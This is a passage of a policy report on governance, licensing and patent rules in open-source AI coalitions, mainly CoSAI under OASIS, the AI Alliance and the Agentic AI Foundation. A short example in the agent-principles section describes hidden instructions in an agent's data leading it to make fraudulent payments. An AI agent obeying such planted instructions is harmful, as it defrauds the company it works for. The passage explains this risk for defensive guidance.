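Critics could fairly call the Association a lobby, based on its own campaign material. The AI Alliance says it created the Association to advocate "independently and assertively" for open source AI. It warns that "the other side is well-organized and well-funded" and that regulation could block open models. Dues pay for a publicity campaign, policy explainers and briefings for Congress, the administration and federal agencies. They also support a proposed policy framework modelled on the Clinton administration's 1997 *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which favoured industry leadership and light regulation of the internet.

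Before it split into two nonprofits, the AI Alliance opposed California's SB 1047, a major safety bill. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and keep the ability to shut down models under their control. It would also have let the state sue over severe harm. On September 24, 2024, the Alliance argued for a veto, saying that it supported "thoughtful AI regulation" but that the bill "does not strike the right balance". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it five days later. OpenAI had also opposed the bill, so opposition was not limited to open developers.

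Many members have a commercial interest in this position. Open models can bring customers to companies that sell chips, servers and consulting, and they weaken competitors that charge for access to closed models. This interest does not make the safety argument wrong. Meta argued at the launch that openness lets more people "work on safety" (quoted in AIwire's *The IBM-Meta AI Alliance Promotes Safe and Open AI Progress*, 2023). NVIDIA's newer coalition, the Open Secure AI Alliance, makes a similar argument about security.

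The argument is strongest for research and testing. Outsiders with a model's weights can examine how it works, repeat one another's experiments and try new defences without its developer's permission. DoomArena gives them a public way to compare those defences. But access does not guarantee that anyone will find a particular flaw. The flaw behind Log4Shell was in Log4j's public code for eight years before an engineer reported it.

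The comparison with open source software is weaker once someone finds a dangerous ability in a model. Log4j's users wanted the fix, even if many were slow to install it, but someone who wants to misuse an open model has no reason to replace it with a safer version. Openness could therefore improve safety for most models and still be a mistake for the few that pose the most serious risks. The Alliance does not appear to have published a threshold above which it would advise a developer to keep a model's weights private.

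## CoSAI's governance under the OASIS Open Project rules

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM helped found the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI). All but IBM had been absent from the AI Alliance's launch. CoSAI has a narrower purpose than the Alliance. It writes guidance and tools for protecting AI systems from attack, and its charter does not favour open models over closed ones. CoSAI began with a complete set of rules because OASIS applies the same Open Project Rules to all its Open Projects. The founders had to supply only a charter, at least one named contributor and enough money.

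### Launch and sponsors

OASIS (2024) announced CoSAI on July 18, 2024, at the Aspen Security Forum. Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and PayPal joined as Premier Sponsors, the top tier. The other founding sponsors were Amazon, Anthropic, Chainguard, Cisco, Cohere, GenLab, OpenAI and Wiz.

A year later, CoSAI had more than 45 partner organisations, including many small companies that sell AI security products. Meta became a Premier Sponsor in February 2026. OASIS's *Meta Joins Coalition for Secure AI as Premier Sponsor* (2026) lists nine others: EY, Google, IBM, Microsoft, NVIDIA, PayPal, Snyk, Trend Micro and Zscaler. Intel had moved to the cheaper general tier by July 2025. Palo Alto Networks and Protect AI were Premier Sponsors that month but are missing from the 2026 list.

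According to CoSAI's *Join Us*, a Premier Sponsor pays $70,000 a year. General sponsors pay between $2,600 and $31,500 depending on headcount, and universities and nonprofit trade associations pay $1,300. At those rates, the ten Premier Sponsors together contribute $700,000 a year, which is less than OpenSSF receives from three of its Premier members.

### What the workstreams have produced

CoSAI began with three workstreams and added a fourth, on AI agents, in June 2025. The table is based on CoSAI's July 2026 review (CoSAI, 2026) and its later announcements.

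| Workstream | Main outputs |
|---|---|
| Software supply chain security | Supply chain paper (June 2025), *Signing ML Artifacts* (September 2025), Artifact Integrity Maturity Model (October 2026) |
| Preparing defenders | *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (July 2025), *Zero Trust for AI Systems* (September 2026) |
| AI security risk governance | Risk Map, *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (May 2026) |
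| Secure design for agents | MCP security paper (January 2026, second version in September), agent identity paper (April 2026) |

CoSAI's charter committed it to publishing survey papers on the three founding workstreams by the end of 2024. The papers on the supply chain and on defenders came out about half a year late.

CoSAI's technical steering committee (TSC) released three principles for AI agents in July 2025, which OASIS's *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary* (2025) summarises. The first is that agents should be "human-governed and accountable", with limits on their authority that match the organisation's risk tolerance. The second is that they should be "bounded and resilient", so that each agent gets only the permissions its purpose requires and fails in predictable ways. The third is that they should be "transparent and verifiable", with real-time monitoring and records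 of everything the system does.

In an example from CoSAI's later work on agent identity, a company gives an agent broad access to its financial systems so that it can process invoices. Someone hides instructions in the data the agent reads, and the agent starts making fraudulent payments through an account that several systems share. Under the principles, the agent would have had narrower permissions and a named person responsible for it, and the records would have shown which system made the payments. But each organisation sets its own tolerance for risk, so two companies could follow the principles and still give their agents very different powers.

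The supply chain workstream extends SLSA, OpenSSF's framework for recording how software was built, to AI models so that users can find out who trained a model and whether anyone has changed it since. The Artifact Integrity Maturity Model is meant to help a company decide how much of this assurance it needs. CoSAI introduced it with the example of a team that downloads a modified model from a public site and uses it. The model has no signature, and the team's systems would not have checked for one. If someone discloses a vulnerability months later, the team may struggle to tell whether its copy is affected, much as companies struggled to find Log4j.

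The Risk Map is a framework for identifying, analysing and reducing security risks in AI systems. CoSAI maintains it as software in its own repository. Cisco donated another tool, Project CodeGuard, in February 2026, according to CoSAI's *News & Blogs*. CodeGuard gives AI coding assistants security rules to follow as they write code.

CoSAI also writes guidance on technology that another host controls. In January 2026 it published a paper on the security risks of MCP, which belongs to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation. MCP's maintainers have no duty to adopt CoSAI's guidance. Readers of the paper mostly asked about delegation, for example how to check an agent's authority when a user's request passes through five systems instead of one, so the paper's September version gives auditors a model to check against.

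There is little independent evidence of how many organisations use this work. VE3, a technology company that sponsors CoSAI, said in the anniversary announcement that the guidance had shaped its internal practices and a paper of its own. Other sponsors praised CoSAI without describing any particular use. In July 2026, CoSAI's GitHub front page listed 120 stars for the agents workstream's repository and 92 for the Risk Map. The AI Alliance's testing project had six, so CoSAI's work has attracted more interest from developers. These are small numbers, though, for a group that includes most of the largest AI companies.

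### Who decides

A Project Governing Board (PGB) runs each Open Project. OASIS's *Open Project Rules* (2022) let every sponsor appoint one voting member, whatever it pays, so a start-up that pays $2,600 has the same vote as Google. Each Technical Steering Committee (TSC) also sends one voting member, and CoSAI has one TSC.

CoSAI's largest sponsors have no voting advantage on its board, unlike top-tier members of the Linux Foundation's funds. But many of the smaller sponsors sell security products and would benefit from guidance that recommends what those products do. Adversa AI, which sells attack testing for AI systems, helps lead the workstream on agents. Experts who write standards often have a commercial interest in them, though public drafts at least let outsiders check for bias.

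Premier Sponsors get more influence over technical work. CoSAI's governance rules (CoSAI, 2024), which the board last amended in October 2025, let each Premier Sponsor and founding sponsor take a seat on the TSC. People from outside the sponsor organizations get at least two seats and at most one per active workstream. The amended rules still refer to three workstreams, although the fourth had started months earlier. In 2026 the committee added three nonprofits: the Cloud Security Alliance, the AI Alliance and OWASP, which works on software security. They presumably hold seats reserved for non-sponsors.

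The TSC must choose its board representative from these non-sponsor seats, so that no company gets a second vote that way. Such a rule at OpenSSF would have kept GitHub from gaining a second board seat in 2025.

CoSAI's rules on common ownership are weaker than OpenSSF's. They limit each "legal entity" to one voting seat on the Technical Steering Committee, but a subsidiary is a separate legal entity. Board votes are allocated to individual sponsors rather than corporate groups, so IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat, which have both sponsored CoSAI, could apparently cast two votes. OpenSSF also allows a corporate group two votes, but the Open Project Rules do not appear to stop a group with three sponsoring companies from casting three.

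The TSC oversees the workstreams and advises the board, but under the rules only the board can approve an official release. David LaBianca of Google and Omar Santos of Cisco chair the board, and J.R. Rao of IBM and Akila Srinivasan of Anthropic chair the TSC.

None of these people can amend the Open Project Rules, which belong to OASIS. Its board approved the current version on June 14, 2022, with immediate effect, and OASIS told its members on July 1. New rules apply to existing projects as soon as the board adopts them, whereas LF Projects usually gives notice. However, OASIS cannot change a contributor agreement that someone has already signed. CoSAI's sponsors have some influence over OASIS because they can vote in its board elections. OASIS's *Board of Directors* lists people from Anthropic, EY, Microsoft and NVIDIA, all of which have sponsored CoSAI.

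### Contributions, notice and appeals

Anyone may comment on CoSAI's work or report a mistake, whether or not they belong to OASIS. Contributors of text or code must first sign a contributor licence agreement, but they do not have to pay a fee or work for a sponsor. Workstreams usually meet every week or two, and subscribers to a workstream's mailing list receive invitations.

The workstreams make most decisions by *lazy consensus*: a proposal goes ahead unless someone objects. Anyone proposing a major change should allow at least seven working days for comments. Finished work needs more approval. The workstream's leaders request a five-day review by the TSC and the board, then a majority of TSC members must vote in favour, and finally the board calls for consensus over three to five days.

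OASIS rules require the board to notify all contributors at least fourteen days before it starts a vote or a call for consensus on a release. If the TSC votes as soon as its five-day review ends, that notice has to go out about nine days before the review begins. CoSAI's procedure does not mention the notice requirement, so a workstream that followed only that procedure could easily break the OASIS rule.

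A two-week wait, though short for a white paper, would be long for a warning about an attack already under way. Contributors could post the warning in a public repository immediately, but it would not have the board's approval.

OASIS also protects access to meetings. The chairs of the board and the TSC must schedule meetings in advance, should let as many contributors attend as practical, and must publish a note of the outcome. Anyone can appeal to the OASIS Open Projects administrator if a meeting or decision was set up in a way that excluded a board member or contributor. By contrast, OpenSSF's board meetings are private by default.

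The rules describe a person who files a bug report as a contributor, so on a literal reading that person could appeal against a closed board meeting. OASIS's handbook for Open Projects uses "contributor" only for people who have signed the licence agreement, which seems closer to what OASIS intended. The right to appeal is also limited in practice, because someone has to learn about the meeting before they can object to it, and the rules do not specify what happens to a decision if the appeal succeeds.

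### Section 9: public tools and permanent records

Section 9 of the Open Project Rules restricts confidential work more than any other part. A project may not "conduct official business or technical discussions" or store documents on systems that OASIS has not designated. Contributions, comments, decisions and records of discussions must all be on the designated tools.

Those tools must be publicly visible, and OASIS must keep a public archive of every mailing list and threaded discussion. The section has no exception for security, trade secrets or work in progress. For a meeting or call, the rules require only the public note of its outcome, not a transcript.

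OASIS promises that neither it nor any successor organisation will ever restrict free access to material contributed to a project's repositories. Nobody may delete contributed content. A maintainer can mark a document as superseded or replace it with a better version, but the original must remain available. The repositories stay open even after a project closes.

OASIS qualifies the promise in three ways: it does not have to exist forever, keep a website running forever, or keep material that the law requires it to remove. Only the last of these lets OASIS take down a particular document while the rest of the archive stays up. It would cover a court order in a copyright case, but not a contributor who simply regrets posting something. If an engineer accidentally posted details of their employer's unreleased product, the employer would need a legal ground for removal, and the rules give the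 project's maintainers no power to delete the post at the employer's request.

These rules make sense for technical standards. A company that builds a product around a specification needs to know that the text will remain available, and anyone who suspects a patent ambush like Dell's can check who proposed each clause. The rules are much less suited to handling a working attack on a current model, because publication cannot be undone. A company can still investigate a flaw privately, wait for a fix and then contribute what it learned, but it cannot do the confidential part as official CoSAI business.

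### Where CoSAI's practice is less public

The repositories appear to follow Section 9. CoSAI listed eleven public repositories on GitHub in April 2026, but it could also have private ones, which GitHub does not show to outsiders. The TSC publishes its minutes, and the workstreams' mailing lists have public archives.

Drafts are less visible because participants write them in a shared Google Drive. According to CoSAI's *Onboarding information for new Workstream members*, people can open the drive only after joining the workstream, and they need a signed licence agreement to edit the files. CoSAI's governance rules also refer to Slack channels and to meeting recordings for TSC members who could not attend, but they don't mention a public archive of either.

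OASIS may have authorised these tools, which would satisfy the rule on location. But a folder that only members can open is not "publicly visible" in the ordinary sense, so the drafts seem to fall short of Section 9. The practical harm is probably small, since anyone can join a workstream without paying. That also makes the folder a poor place for secrets, because a rival's employee or an attacker could ask for access on the same terms as everyone else.

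OASIS expects Open Projects to work in public view, but under its handbook a project may request private GitHub discussions for its teams "if needed". The handbook does not define when they are needed, and because it only supplements the rules, it is unclear how such a discussion could comply with Section 9. OASIS also has a policy for handling reports of vulnerabilities in its own work products. The policy might cover a flaw in CodeGuard, but it would not cover one in Claude or Gemini, which are not OASIS products.

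Sponsors also have some contact outside the project's tools. In August 2025, CoSAI (2025) invited its members to a reception and dinner in Las Vegas, with up to three guests from each sponsor. The dinner was part of an invitation-only forum on AI security for about 200 people. Section 9 does not prohibit such a dinner, as long as the guests do not conduct the project's official business or technical discussions there.

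### What the charter covers

CoSAI's charter describes its scope as "broad by design", covering how to build, integrate, deploy and operate AI systems securely. The aim is to reduce security risks specific to AI, including model theft, training data poisoning and *prompt injection*, in which an attacker puts malicious instructions into what a model reads. The charter also lists several ways to extract private information from a model, such as working out whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

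It then excludes misinformation, hallucinations, hateful or abusive content, bias, and the generation of malware or phishing messages, along with anything else "in the domain of content safety". Broadly, CoSAI protects AI systems from attackers and leaves each developer to decide what its models should refuse to produce.

The boundary of CoSAI's scope is less clear in practice. CoSAI lists "scaled abuse prevention" among the risks it covers, and its second workstream prepares defenders for AI models with offensive cyber capabilities. CoSAI can therefore advise a hospital on resisting malware that an AI system wrote, but the charter excludes work on stopping the system from writing it. CoSAI's *Mission and Scope* also lists recommendations for preventing the abuse of public language models as a planned output, which would be hard to write without discussing what the models should refuse.

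For the most capable models, CoSAI's scope clearly covers theft, mostly excludes misuse, and partly covers loss of control. CoSAI's *Zero Trust for AI Systems* treats the AI system as a possible insider threat and argues that decisions about what it may access should be made outside the model. This security measure should help whether an attacker has manipulated the model or the model has gone wrong by itself. Training a model to have safe aims is a different kind of work, and nothing in the charter suggests that CoSAI would do it.

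### What would need a new project

Under Rule 5.6, the board may amend this scope only to remove an ambiguity or narrow it. Either change requires a Special Majority Vote, which OASIS defines as two-thirds of all eligible voters in favour and no more than a quarter against. The board can amend other parts of the charter by a simple majority of all voting members, for example to add planned outputs that are within the scope.

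The rule protects companies that join on the basis of the original charter. Their patent promises depend partly on the scope, so they would be reluctant to join if other sponsors could later extend the scope to cover a different part of their business.

Under Rule 2.1, the scope limits only the approval of "Standards Track Work Products", the documents that can eventually become OASIS standards. The rules for ordinary releases contain no such limit, and the board may release anything composed of contributions to the project, "of any nature". CoSAI's published outputs so far are mainly papers and tools, and it does not appear to have approved a formal specification, so Rule 2.1 has probably never constrained its work.

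The table applies these rules to six possible subjects. The last column shows whether CoSAI could move work on each subject onto the standards track without a new project.

| Subject | Paper or tool | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Signing model files and recording their origin | Yes | Yes |
| Protecting model weights from theft | Yes | Yes |
| Proving which person an AI agent acts for | Yes | Yes |
| Making AI-written code more secure | Yes, as with CodeGuard | Uncertain |
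| Stopping a model from writing malware | Allowed by the release rules, but outside the charter | No |
| Stopping a model from helping to make a biological weapon | Allowed by the release rules, but probably outside the charter | Probably not |

In September 2026, CoSAI hosted a working session on a proposed Open Delegation and Identity Standard for agents. This proposal may be the first real test of the Open Project rules. To become an OASIS standard, a CoSAI specification would need two weeks' notice, a Special Majority Vote of the board and statements from three organisations that have used it, followed by OASIS's own public review. Those statements would also be better evidence of use than CoSAI has now.

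It is unclear whether CoSAI's scope includes insecure AI-written code, because the scope covers risks "specific to AI systems" and insecure code is an old problem. The board could vote to clarify that the phrase includes code from an AI assistant, but it could not plausibly call adding malware generation a clarification, because the charter excludes malware generation by name.

CoSAI's charter excludes "content safety" but does not define it, so it is unclear whether the exclusion covers a model that gives instructions for making a biological weapon. It probably does, because the charter's examples all concern harmful or unreliable output, and such instructions are harmful output. CoSAI could still help protect the model from theft.

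Another planned output is only partly within CoSAI's scope. *Mission and Scope* mentions "responsible scaling policies", a term AI developers use for commitments to add safeguards as their models become more capable. CoSAI could standardise the parts about securing model weights, but a threshold based on whether a model can help with biological weapons would probably be out of scope. None of the outputs in CoSAI's July 2026 review is such a policy.

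CoSAI does not appear to have amended its scope since 2024. It renamed its third workstream and added a fourth, but workstreams organise the work without setting its limits. Sponsors who wanted to standardise an excluded subject could start another Open Project fairly easily. They would need enough dues to meet OASIS's minimum, at least one named contributor and a new charter. OASIS aims to launch a project within five business days of the final submission. A new project could have a scope that included malware standards, but Section 9 would still apply, so starting one would not make confidential work possible.

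Under its charter, CoSAI also expects to work with other groups, including OpenSSF, the AI Alliance and the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum works on AI safety, so it is better suited to much of the work that CoSAI excludes.

### The OASIS antitrust guidelines

OASIS adopted its antitrust rules on February 8, 2008, about three months after the Linux Foundation last amended its own. The board approved the draft but changed "Policy" to "Guidelines" in its title, according to the minutes published by OASIS (2008). Sponsors must still follow the rules, since OASIS's *Policies & Guidelines* lists them among the terms of the membership agreement for Open Projects.

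It is less clear how the OASIS antitrust guidelines bind a volunteer who has signed only a contributor agreement. CoSAI's governance rules require everyone to follow the OASIS code of conduct, the Open Project Rules and the intellectual property terms, but do not mention the antitrust guidelines. The Linux Foundation's antitrust policy, by contrast, expressly covers non-members who take part in working groups. Antitrust law itself still applies to a volunteer employed by an AI company and to the employer.

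OASIS's *Antitrust Guidelines*, a summary for its employees, lists four prohibited subjects: product pricing, distribution methods or channels, the division of markets or territories, and the allocation of customers or suppliers. It also prohibits any other subject that competitors should not discuss. The Linux Foundation's list of ten prohibited subjects is much more detailed.

Unlike the Linux Foundation's list, the OASIS summary does not mention a product's characteristics or introduction date. This difference matters most for unreleased models. The general clause should cover release dates, which are sensitive between competitors, but safety test results are harder to classify. The shorter list may leave more room for lawful conversations, but it also gives engineers less warning before a conversation breaks the law. The general clause is almost circular, because people have to know what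 is inappropriate before they can apply it.

OASIS expects its employees to step in immediately if a discussion drifts towards a prohibited subject, redirect or end the discussion, and document the incident. The Linux Foundation relies on participants to interrupt, which employees may find easier because they have no competing product to protect. The OASIS approach works only when an employee is present, and volunteers run many of CoSAI's workstream meetings. The duty extends to social events, so it would apply to any OASIS employee at the Las Vegas dinner. Staff are not supposed to give antitrust advice and should refer members' questions to lawyers.

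A mailing list discussion gives some idea of how OASIS interpreted its rules. In *Standards and Antitrust* (2008), Robert Weir of IBM urged people planning a new OASIS committee to be careful about antitrust. Andrew Updegrove, who also advises the Linux Foundation, agreed, writing as OASIS's lawyer. The advice in the discussion was never to recommend action against a vendor by name. For example, a proposal could aim to increase competition in desktop software but not to hurt Microsoft.

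That advice still suits CoSAI, whose sponsors compete in AI models and security products. A paper can recommend that companies refuse unsigned models, and each reader can decide whether to follow the recommendation. If the paper told readers to avoid one developer's models, that developer could argue that its competitors had organised a boycott.

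## CoSAI's licences, contributor agreements and patent promises

Anyone can download CoSAI's papers and tools for free, but copyright and patent law affect what a company may do with them. Copyright restricts copying of a particular text or piece of code. A patent covers a method, and its owner can enforce it even against someone who invented the same method independently. OASIS handles copyright mainly through the licence on each repository, and patents mainly through promises that contributors and board members make in signed agreements. Those promises take effect only when a project approves a formal specification, which CoSAI does not appear to have done.

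### One licence for each repository

A project's board chooses each repository's licence from a list of nine in OASIS's Open Project Rules. Eight are "implementer-class" licences: Apache 2.0, MIT, BSD-3-Clause, CC0, two versions of the Eclipse Public License and two of CC-BY. The ninth is for collections of data, and OASIS added it in January 2022, according to Ensign (2022). The broader of the two patent promises does not cover repositories under the data licence.

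OASIS may add other widely used open licences to the list, but a project cannot write its own. All nine licences on the list allow anyone to use the material for any purpose, so a project could not publish a tool on condition that nobody uses it to attack AI systems, or share a document only with readers who agree to keep it secret.

CoSAI uses two of the nine licences. Its *OP Charter* assigns CC-BY 4.0 to documents and data, and Apache 2.0 to code and models. CC-BY 4.0 lets people copy, translate, adapt and sell a text if they credit its source, but it expressly excludes patent rights. Apache 2.0 gives similar freedom with code and includes a patent licence from each contributor.

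### The individual's agreement and the employer's

Many Linux Foundation projects accept a one-line sign-off with each change. OASIS instead requires a contributor licence agreement, which engineers can accept online when they first propose a change. Under OASIS Open's *Individual Contributor License Agreement (i-CLA)*, engineers keep ownership of their work but license it to everyone on the repository's terms. They also give OASIS a separate, irrevocable copyright licence, accept the patent promises and confirm that they have the right to do so.

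Engineers often do not have that right, because their employer owns what they write at work. The employer therefore signs OASIS Open's *Entity Contributor License Agreement*, which covers everything its staff submit to the project, now and in the future.

OASIS's documents differ on what happens if the employer has not signed. Under the Open Project Rules, the project "must decline" the engineer's contributions. Under the individual agreement, it only "may choose to decline" them, and OASIS Open's *Contributor License Agreements*, an overview page, describes the employer's agreement as optional. The Rules are the governing document, so their stricter version should prevail. Under the Rules, an individual agreement signed by someone who represents a company also has no effect until the company signs. If a maintainer accepted such a contribution before then, the project could be left with text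 that it has no clear right to publish but cannot delete under its own rules.

People can comment or report bugs without signing anything, which leaves a small gap in the patent promises. If an outsider suggests a patented technique in a comment and a maintainer writes it into the document, the outsider has signed no patent promise. OASIS's traditional technical committees deal with this by requiring outsiders to accept a feedback licence, which includes a patent commitment, before sending suggestions.

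A company can also sponsor CoSAI without making any patent promise. According to OASIS Open's *Membership Agreement* (2025), a sponsor that does not sign the entity agreement cannot sit on the board, and OASIS will not list it as having made licence commitments. CoSAI's list of sponsors therefore does not reliably show what each company has promised.

CoSAI has added its own rules for text written with AI. Contributors must disclose their use of AI and confirm that they have the right to donate the output under the repository's licence. Neither OASIS nor CoSAI checks whether they have that right. CoSAI recommends using reputable AI systems to reduce the risk of including infringing material. It also asks editors to consider using a variety of tools, so that CoSAI does not appear to favour one vendor.

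### The two patent promises

Section 15.3 of the Open Project Rules contains two non-assertion covenants, which are promises not to enforce certain patents against people who implement a specification. One applies to every contributor who has signed an agreement, and the other only to members of the board.

Contributors promise not to assert any patent that implementing their own contribution would "necessarily" infringe. A company that wrote three pages of a fifty-page specification makes this promise only for those three pages, so it can still enforce its patent on a method that a competitor wrote into page forty.

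Companies with a seat on the board make the patent promise for the whole specification, including parts they did not work on, even if they voted against approval. In CoSAI's case, the promise could cover a large share of the relevant patents, because any sponsor may take a seat and the sponsors include Google, IBM, Microsoft and NVIDIA.

Both promises have limits:

- They apply only to an approved *Project Specification*. Papers, code releases and draft specifications do not trigger them.
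- The board members' promise protects only products that comply with all the mandatory parts of the specification, so a product that implements half of it may not qualify.
- The specification must fall within the charter's scope at the time of approval for the board members' promise to apply.
- A company may suspend or revoke its promise against anyone who alleges, in a lawsuit or merely in writing, that its contribution or the work it contributed to infringes a patent. Everyone else keeps the benefit.

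A sponsor can avoid the wider promise for a draft specification by leaving the board within seven days after the board approves the draft. If the sponsor leaves later, the promise applies to that draft once it becomes a Project Specification, and to later corrections. OASIS also requires fourteen days' notice before approval, so the sponsor's patent lawyers have at least three weeks to read the text. Leaving the board does not release a sponsor from its promise about its own contributions.

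Neither promise binds a company that never took part. OASIS posts a notice in each repository asking anyone who knows of a relevant patent to report it, but nobody has to, and OASIS does not search for patents itself.

### Patent terms in traditional OASIS committees

OASIS's older technical committees instead follow OASIS Open's *Intellectual Property Rights (IPR) Policy* (2014). Each committee chooses one of four modes in its charter and cannot change it without closing and starting again. The mode determines what a participant with an *essential* patent must offer. A patent is essential if nobody can implement the mandatory parts of the standard without infringing it.

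| Mode | May the owner charge? | Other terms | Must the user request a licence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND (reasonable and non-discriminatory) | Yes, a reasonable fee | Open to negotiation if reasonable | Yes |
| RF (royalty-free) on RAND Terms | No | Open to negotiation if reasonable | Yes |
| RF on Limited Terms | No | Only those the policy allows | Yes |
| Non-Assertion | No | None to negotiate | No |

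Under either royalty-free mode, the patent owner may require users to license their own essential patents in return, and may suspend a user's licence if that user sues the owner first over the same standard. RF on RAND Terms lets the owner add other reasonable conditions, while RF on Limited Terms allows little more than administrative details such as the choice of law.

OASIS introduced the first three modes in 2005 (Taft, 2005, *OASIS Overhauls Intellectual Property Rights Policy*). Four years later it added non-assertion, which Taft (2009), in *OASIS*, described as a nod to the open source community. A company that sells one product can manage requesting a licence, but this suits open source badly because anyone may download, change and pass on the code, and each of those people might need their own licence. An Open Project's promises work much like the non-assertion mode.

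The committees' policy protects users better in some respects. Participants must disclose any patent they know of that may be essential, whereas Open Projects only ask for disclosure. The policy also binds companies under common ownership, while the Open Project promises cover patents "licensable by you", which could leave out patents held by a sponsor's parent or sister company. A committee member takes on obligations for the whole standard after sixty days, even if it contributed nothing. In an Open Project, a company that sends engineers but has no board seat makes no promise about anyone else's work.

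Open Projects are stricter with board members, who get no sixty-day grace period and can never charge a fee.

### A patent on signing model weights

Suppose a CoSAI sponsor, Firm A, holds a patent on a way of signing very large models. The method splits the weights into portions, computes a *hash* (a short fingerprint) of each portion in parallel, and signs the list of hashes. Anyone who receives the model can recompute the hashes and compare them with the signed list. The patent is imaginary, but *Signing ML Artifacts* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2025) describes a similar technique. Firm A helps CoSAI publish the method as a guidance paper, then as code, and finally as a specification.

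**If the method is published as a paper,** its users get no protection from patent claims. CC-BY 4.0 lets readers copy and translate the text, but Firm A could still demand royalties from anyone who uses the method. A court might refuse to enforce the patent if Firm A had encouraged people to use the method while hiding its plan to charge royalties, but a user would have to go to court to find out. Unlike Dell, Firm A would not have broken a disclosure rule, because Open Projects do not have one.

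*Signing ML Artifacts* ends with a notice that it is a "Non-Standards Track Work Product" and that the patent provisions of the OASIS policy do not apply. The wording seems to come from OASIS Open's technical committees, which use this category for informative material that carries no patent obligations. Such material carries none in an Open Project either, since Section 15.3 covers only specifications. The notice is easy to miss, and OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) urged companies to adopt model signing quickly without mentioning patents.

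General advice, such as telling companies to check signatures before loading a model, probably carries little patent risk, but describing a specific technique carries more. OASIS Open's *Intellectual Property Rights (IPR) Policy FAQ* warns that even a best-practice document may describe a patented method.

The method is safer to use as code. If Firm A contributes the code under Apache 2.0, it also licenses any of its patents that the contribution necessarily infringes, alone or combined with the project it was submitted to. The licence covers people who use, change or sell that code, and it ends for anyone who sues claiming that the code infringes a patent. It does not cover a company that reads the paper and writes its own program from scratch. If another sponsor wrote the code and Firm A contributed nothing to it, users have no patent licence from Firm A, even if Firm A sits on CoSAI's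 board.

The code for model signing is outside CoSAI. The paper recommends a format and a software library from OpenSSF, so the agreements that people sign with OASIS do not cover contributions to that library. The same experts work in both groups. Maruseac, a Google engineer who edited the CoSAI paper, also helped announce the library's first stable release. NVIDIA has signed every model in its NGC catalogue in this format since March 2025, so an unnoticed patent covering the format could affect many models.

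Once approved as a Project Specification, the method is free for anyone to implement, including in their own code. Firm A's patent promise covers the whole specification if the firm is on the board, but only the signing method if it just contributed that part. If it paid its dues but signed no agreement and contributed nothing, users have no more protection against its patents than they had with the paper.

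Even a board member's patent promise might not cover an optional feature. *Signing ML Artifacts* discusses several ways to package a signature. If a specification allowed three of them and Firm A's patent covered only one, Firm A could argue that nobody "necessarily" infringes the patent, because users could choose another. The policy for technical committees expressly covers the optional parts of a standard, but the Open Project Rules are less clear. Later approval as an OASIS Standard would not settle the question, because the Open Project's patent terms continue to apply.

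| Stage | Who is safe from Firm A's patent | CoSAI outputs at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance paper | Nobody | *Signing ML Artifacts*, the *AI Incident Response Framework*, the MCP security paper |
| Code under Apache 2.0 | Users of that code, if Firm A contributed the relevant part | The Risk Map's software |
| Project Specification | Anyone who implements it fully, if Firm A is on the board or contributed the method | Apparently none |

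Project CodeGuard is harder to classify. OASIS Open's *Cisco Donates Project CodeGuard to Coalition for Secure AI* (2026) describes it as a framework and ruleset. The rules are text that an AI coding assistant reads, so CoSAI could reasonably treat them as documents or as code. Only Apache 2.0 would give users a patent licence from Cisco.

CoSAI nevertheless collects the patent promises from the start. Its *CoSAI Technical Steering Committee (TSC)* page explains that signed agreements allow its work to advance through the OASIS standards process and perhaps to bodies such as ISO. If the board later turned a paper into a specification, it would not have to track down every contributor to get these promises. Until then, companies that adopt CoSAI's guidance rely largely on the sponsors' goodwill and their reluctance to sue customers for following advice the sponsors helped write.

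### Confidential contributions

The policy for technical committees explicitly bars them from considering any contribution that is subject to a confidentiality requirement. OASIS treats everything it receives as non-confidential, however the sender labels it, and contributors confirm that OASIS may freely disclose what they submit. Outsiders who send feedback must give the same assurance.

The Open Project Rules have no equivalent clause, but the contributor agreements have nearly the same effect. Individuals and employers both accept that their contributions go on a public record that OASIS may keep permanently, so a file marked "confidential" would become public if an engineer uploaded it.

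A company can keep its work private, or set the terms on which others see it, until it contributes that work to CoSAI. The coalition's charter gave the example of Google's Secure AI Framework, which was separate from CoSAI unless Google decided to contribute parts of it. By November 2025, Google had donated the framework.

A copyright owner cannot later withdraw the permission it has given. CC-BY 4.0 and the copyright licence in Apache 2.0 are both irrevocable, although CC-BY 4.0 ends for a user who breaks its terms. Each recipient gets a licence directly from the copyright owner, so the owner cannot cancel everyone's rights by making a new arrangement with OASIS. A contributor can end their agreement with OASIS by email, but this presumably affects only future contributions, because the copyright licence in the agreement is irrevocable. The owner can publish later versions on different terms,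 and people can keep using the old version.

These licences are valid only if the contributor had the right to grant them. If an engineer uploaded a customer's secret document without permission, the licence would not bind the customer, who might get a court to order the document's removal. But anyone who copies a Git repository normally receives its full history, so deleting the file from OASIS's site would leave those copies intact.

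Information also generally loses its trade secret protection once it is public. Most countries grant patents only for inventions that were not public when the owner applied, although the United States gives inventors a year after their own disclosure to apply. To get a patent in most countries, Firm A would therefore need to apply before CoSAI posted the first draft.

Copyright does not restrict the use of ideas, so anyone who had read about a way to steal a model's weights could still use the method after the text was removed.

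## Paid seats and corporate influence in the Agentic AI Foundation

The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) ties votes much more closely to dues than CoSAI does, and the membership tier that holds most of the votes is already full. The Linux Foundation launched AAIF on December 9, 2025. It is a directed fund whose members pay for staff, events and other support for open source projects on AI agents, including the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

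The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) announced eight Platinum members at its launch: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Three of them donated the first projects. Anthropic gave MCP, Block gave goose, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, and OpenAI gave AGENTS.md, a format for telling coding agents how a project works. Some of the eight are mainly users of AI models. For example, Block provides payment services and Bloomberg sells financial data.

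### What each tier costs

Every paying member of the Agentic AI Foundation must also hold at least Silver membership of the Linux Foundation, so the Agentic AI Foundation publishes two sets of annual prices. Those in the third column include the Linux Foundation membership fee, for companies that don't already have that membership.

| Tier | AAIF dues | Total for a newcomer | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|
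| Platinum (limit of eight, sold out) | $350,000 | $370,000 | A guaranteed board seat |
| Gold | $200,000 | $220,000 | May nominate someone for a shared board seat |
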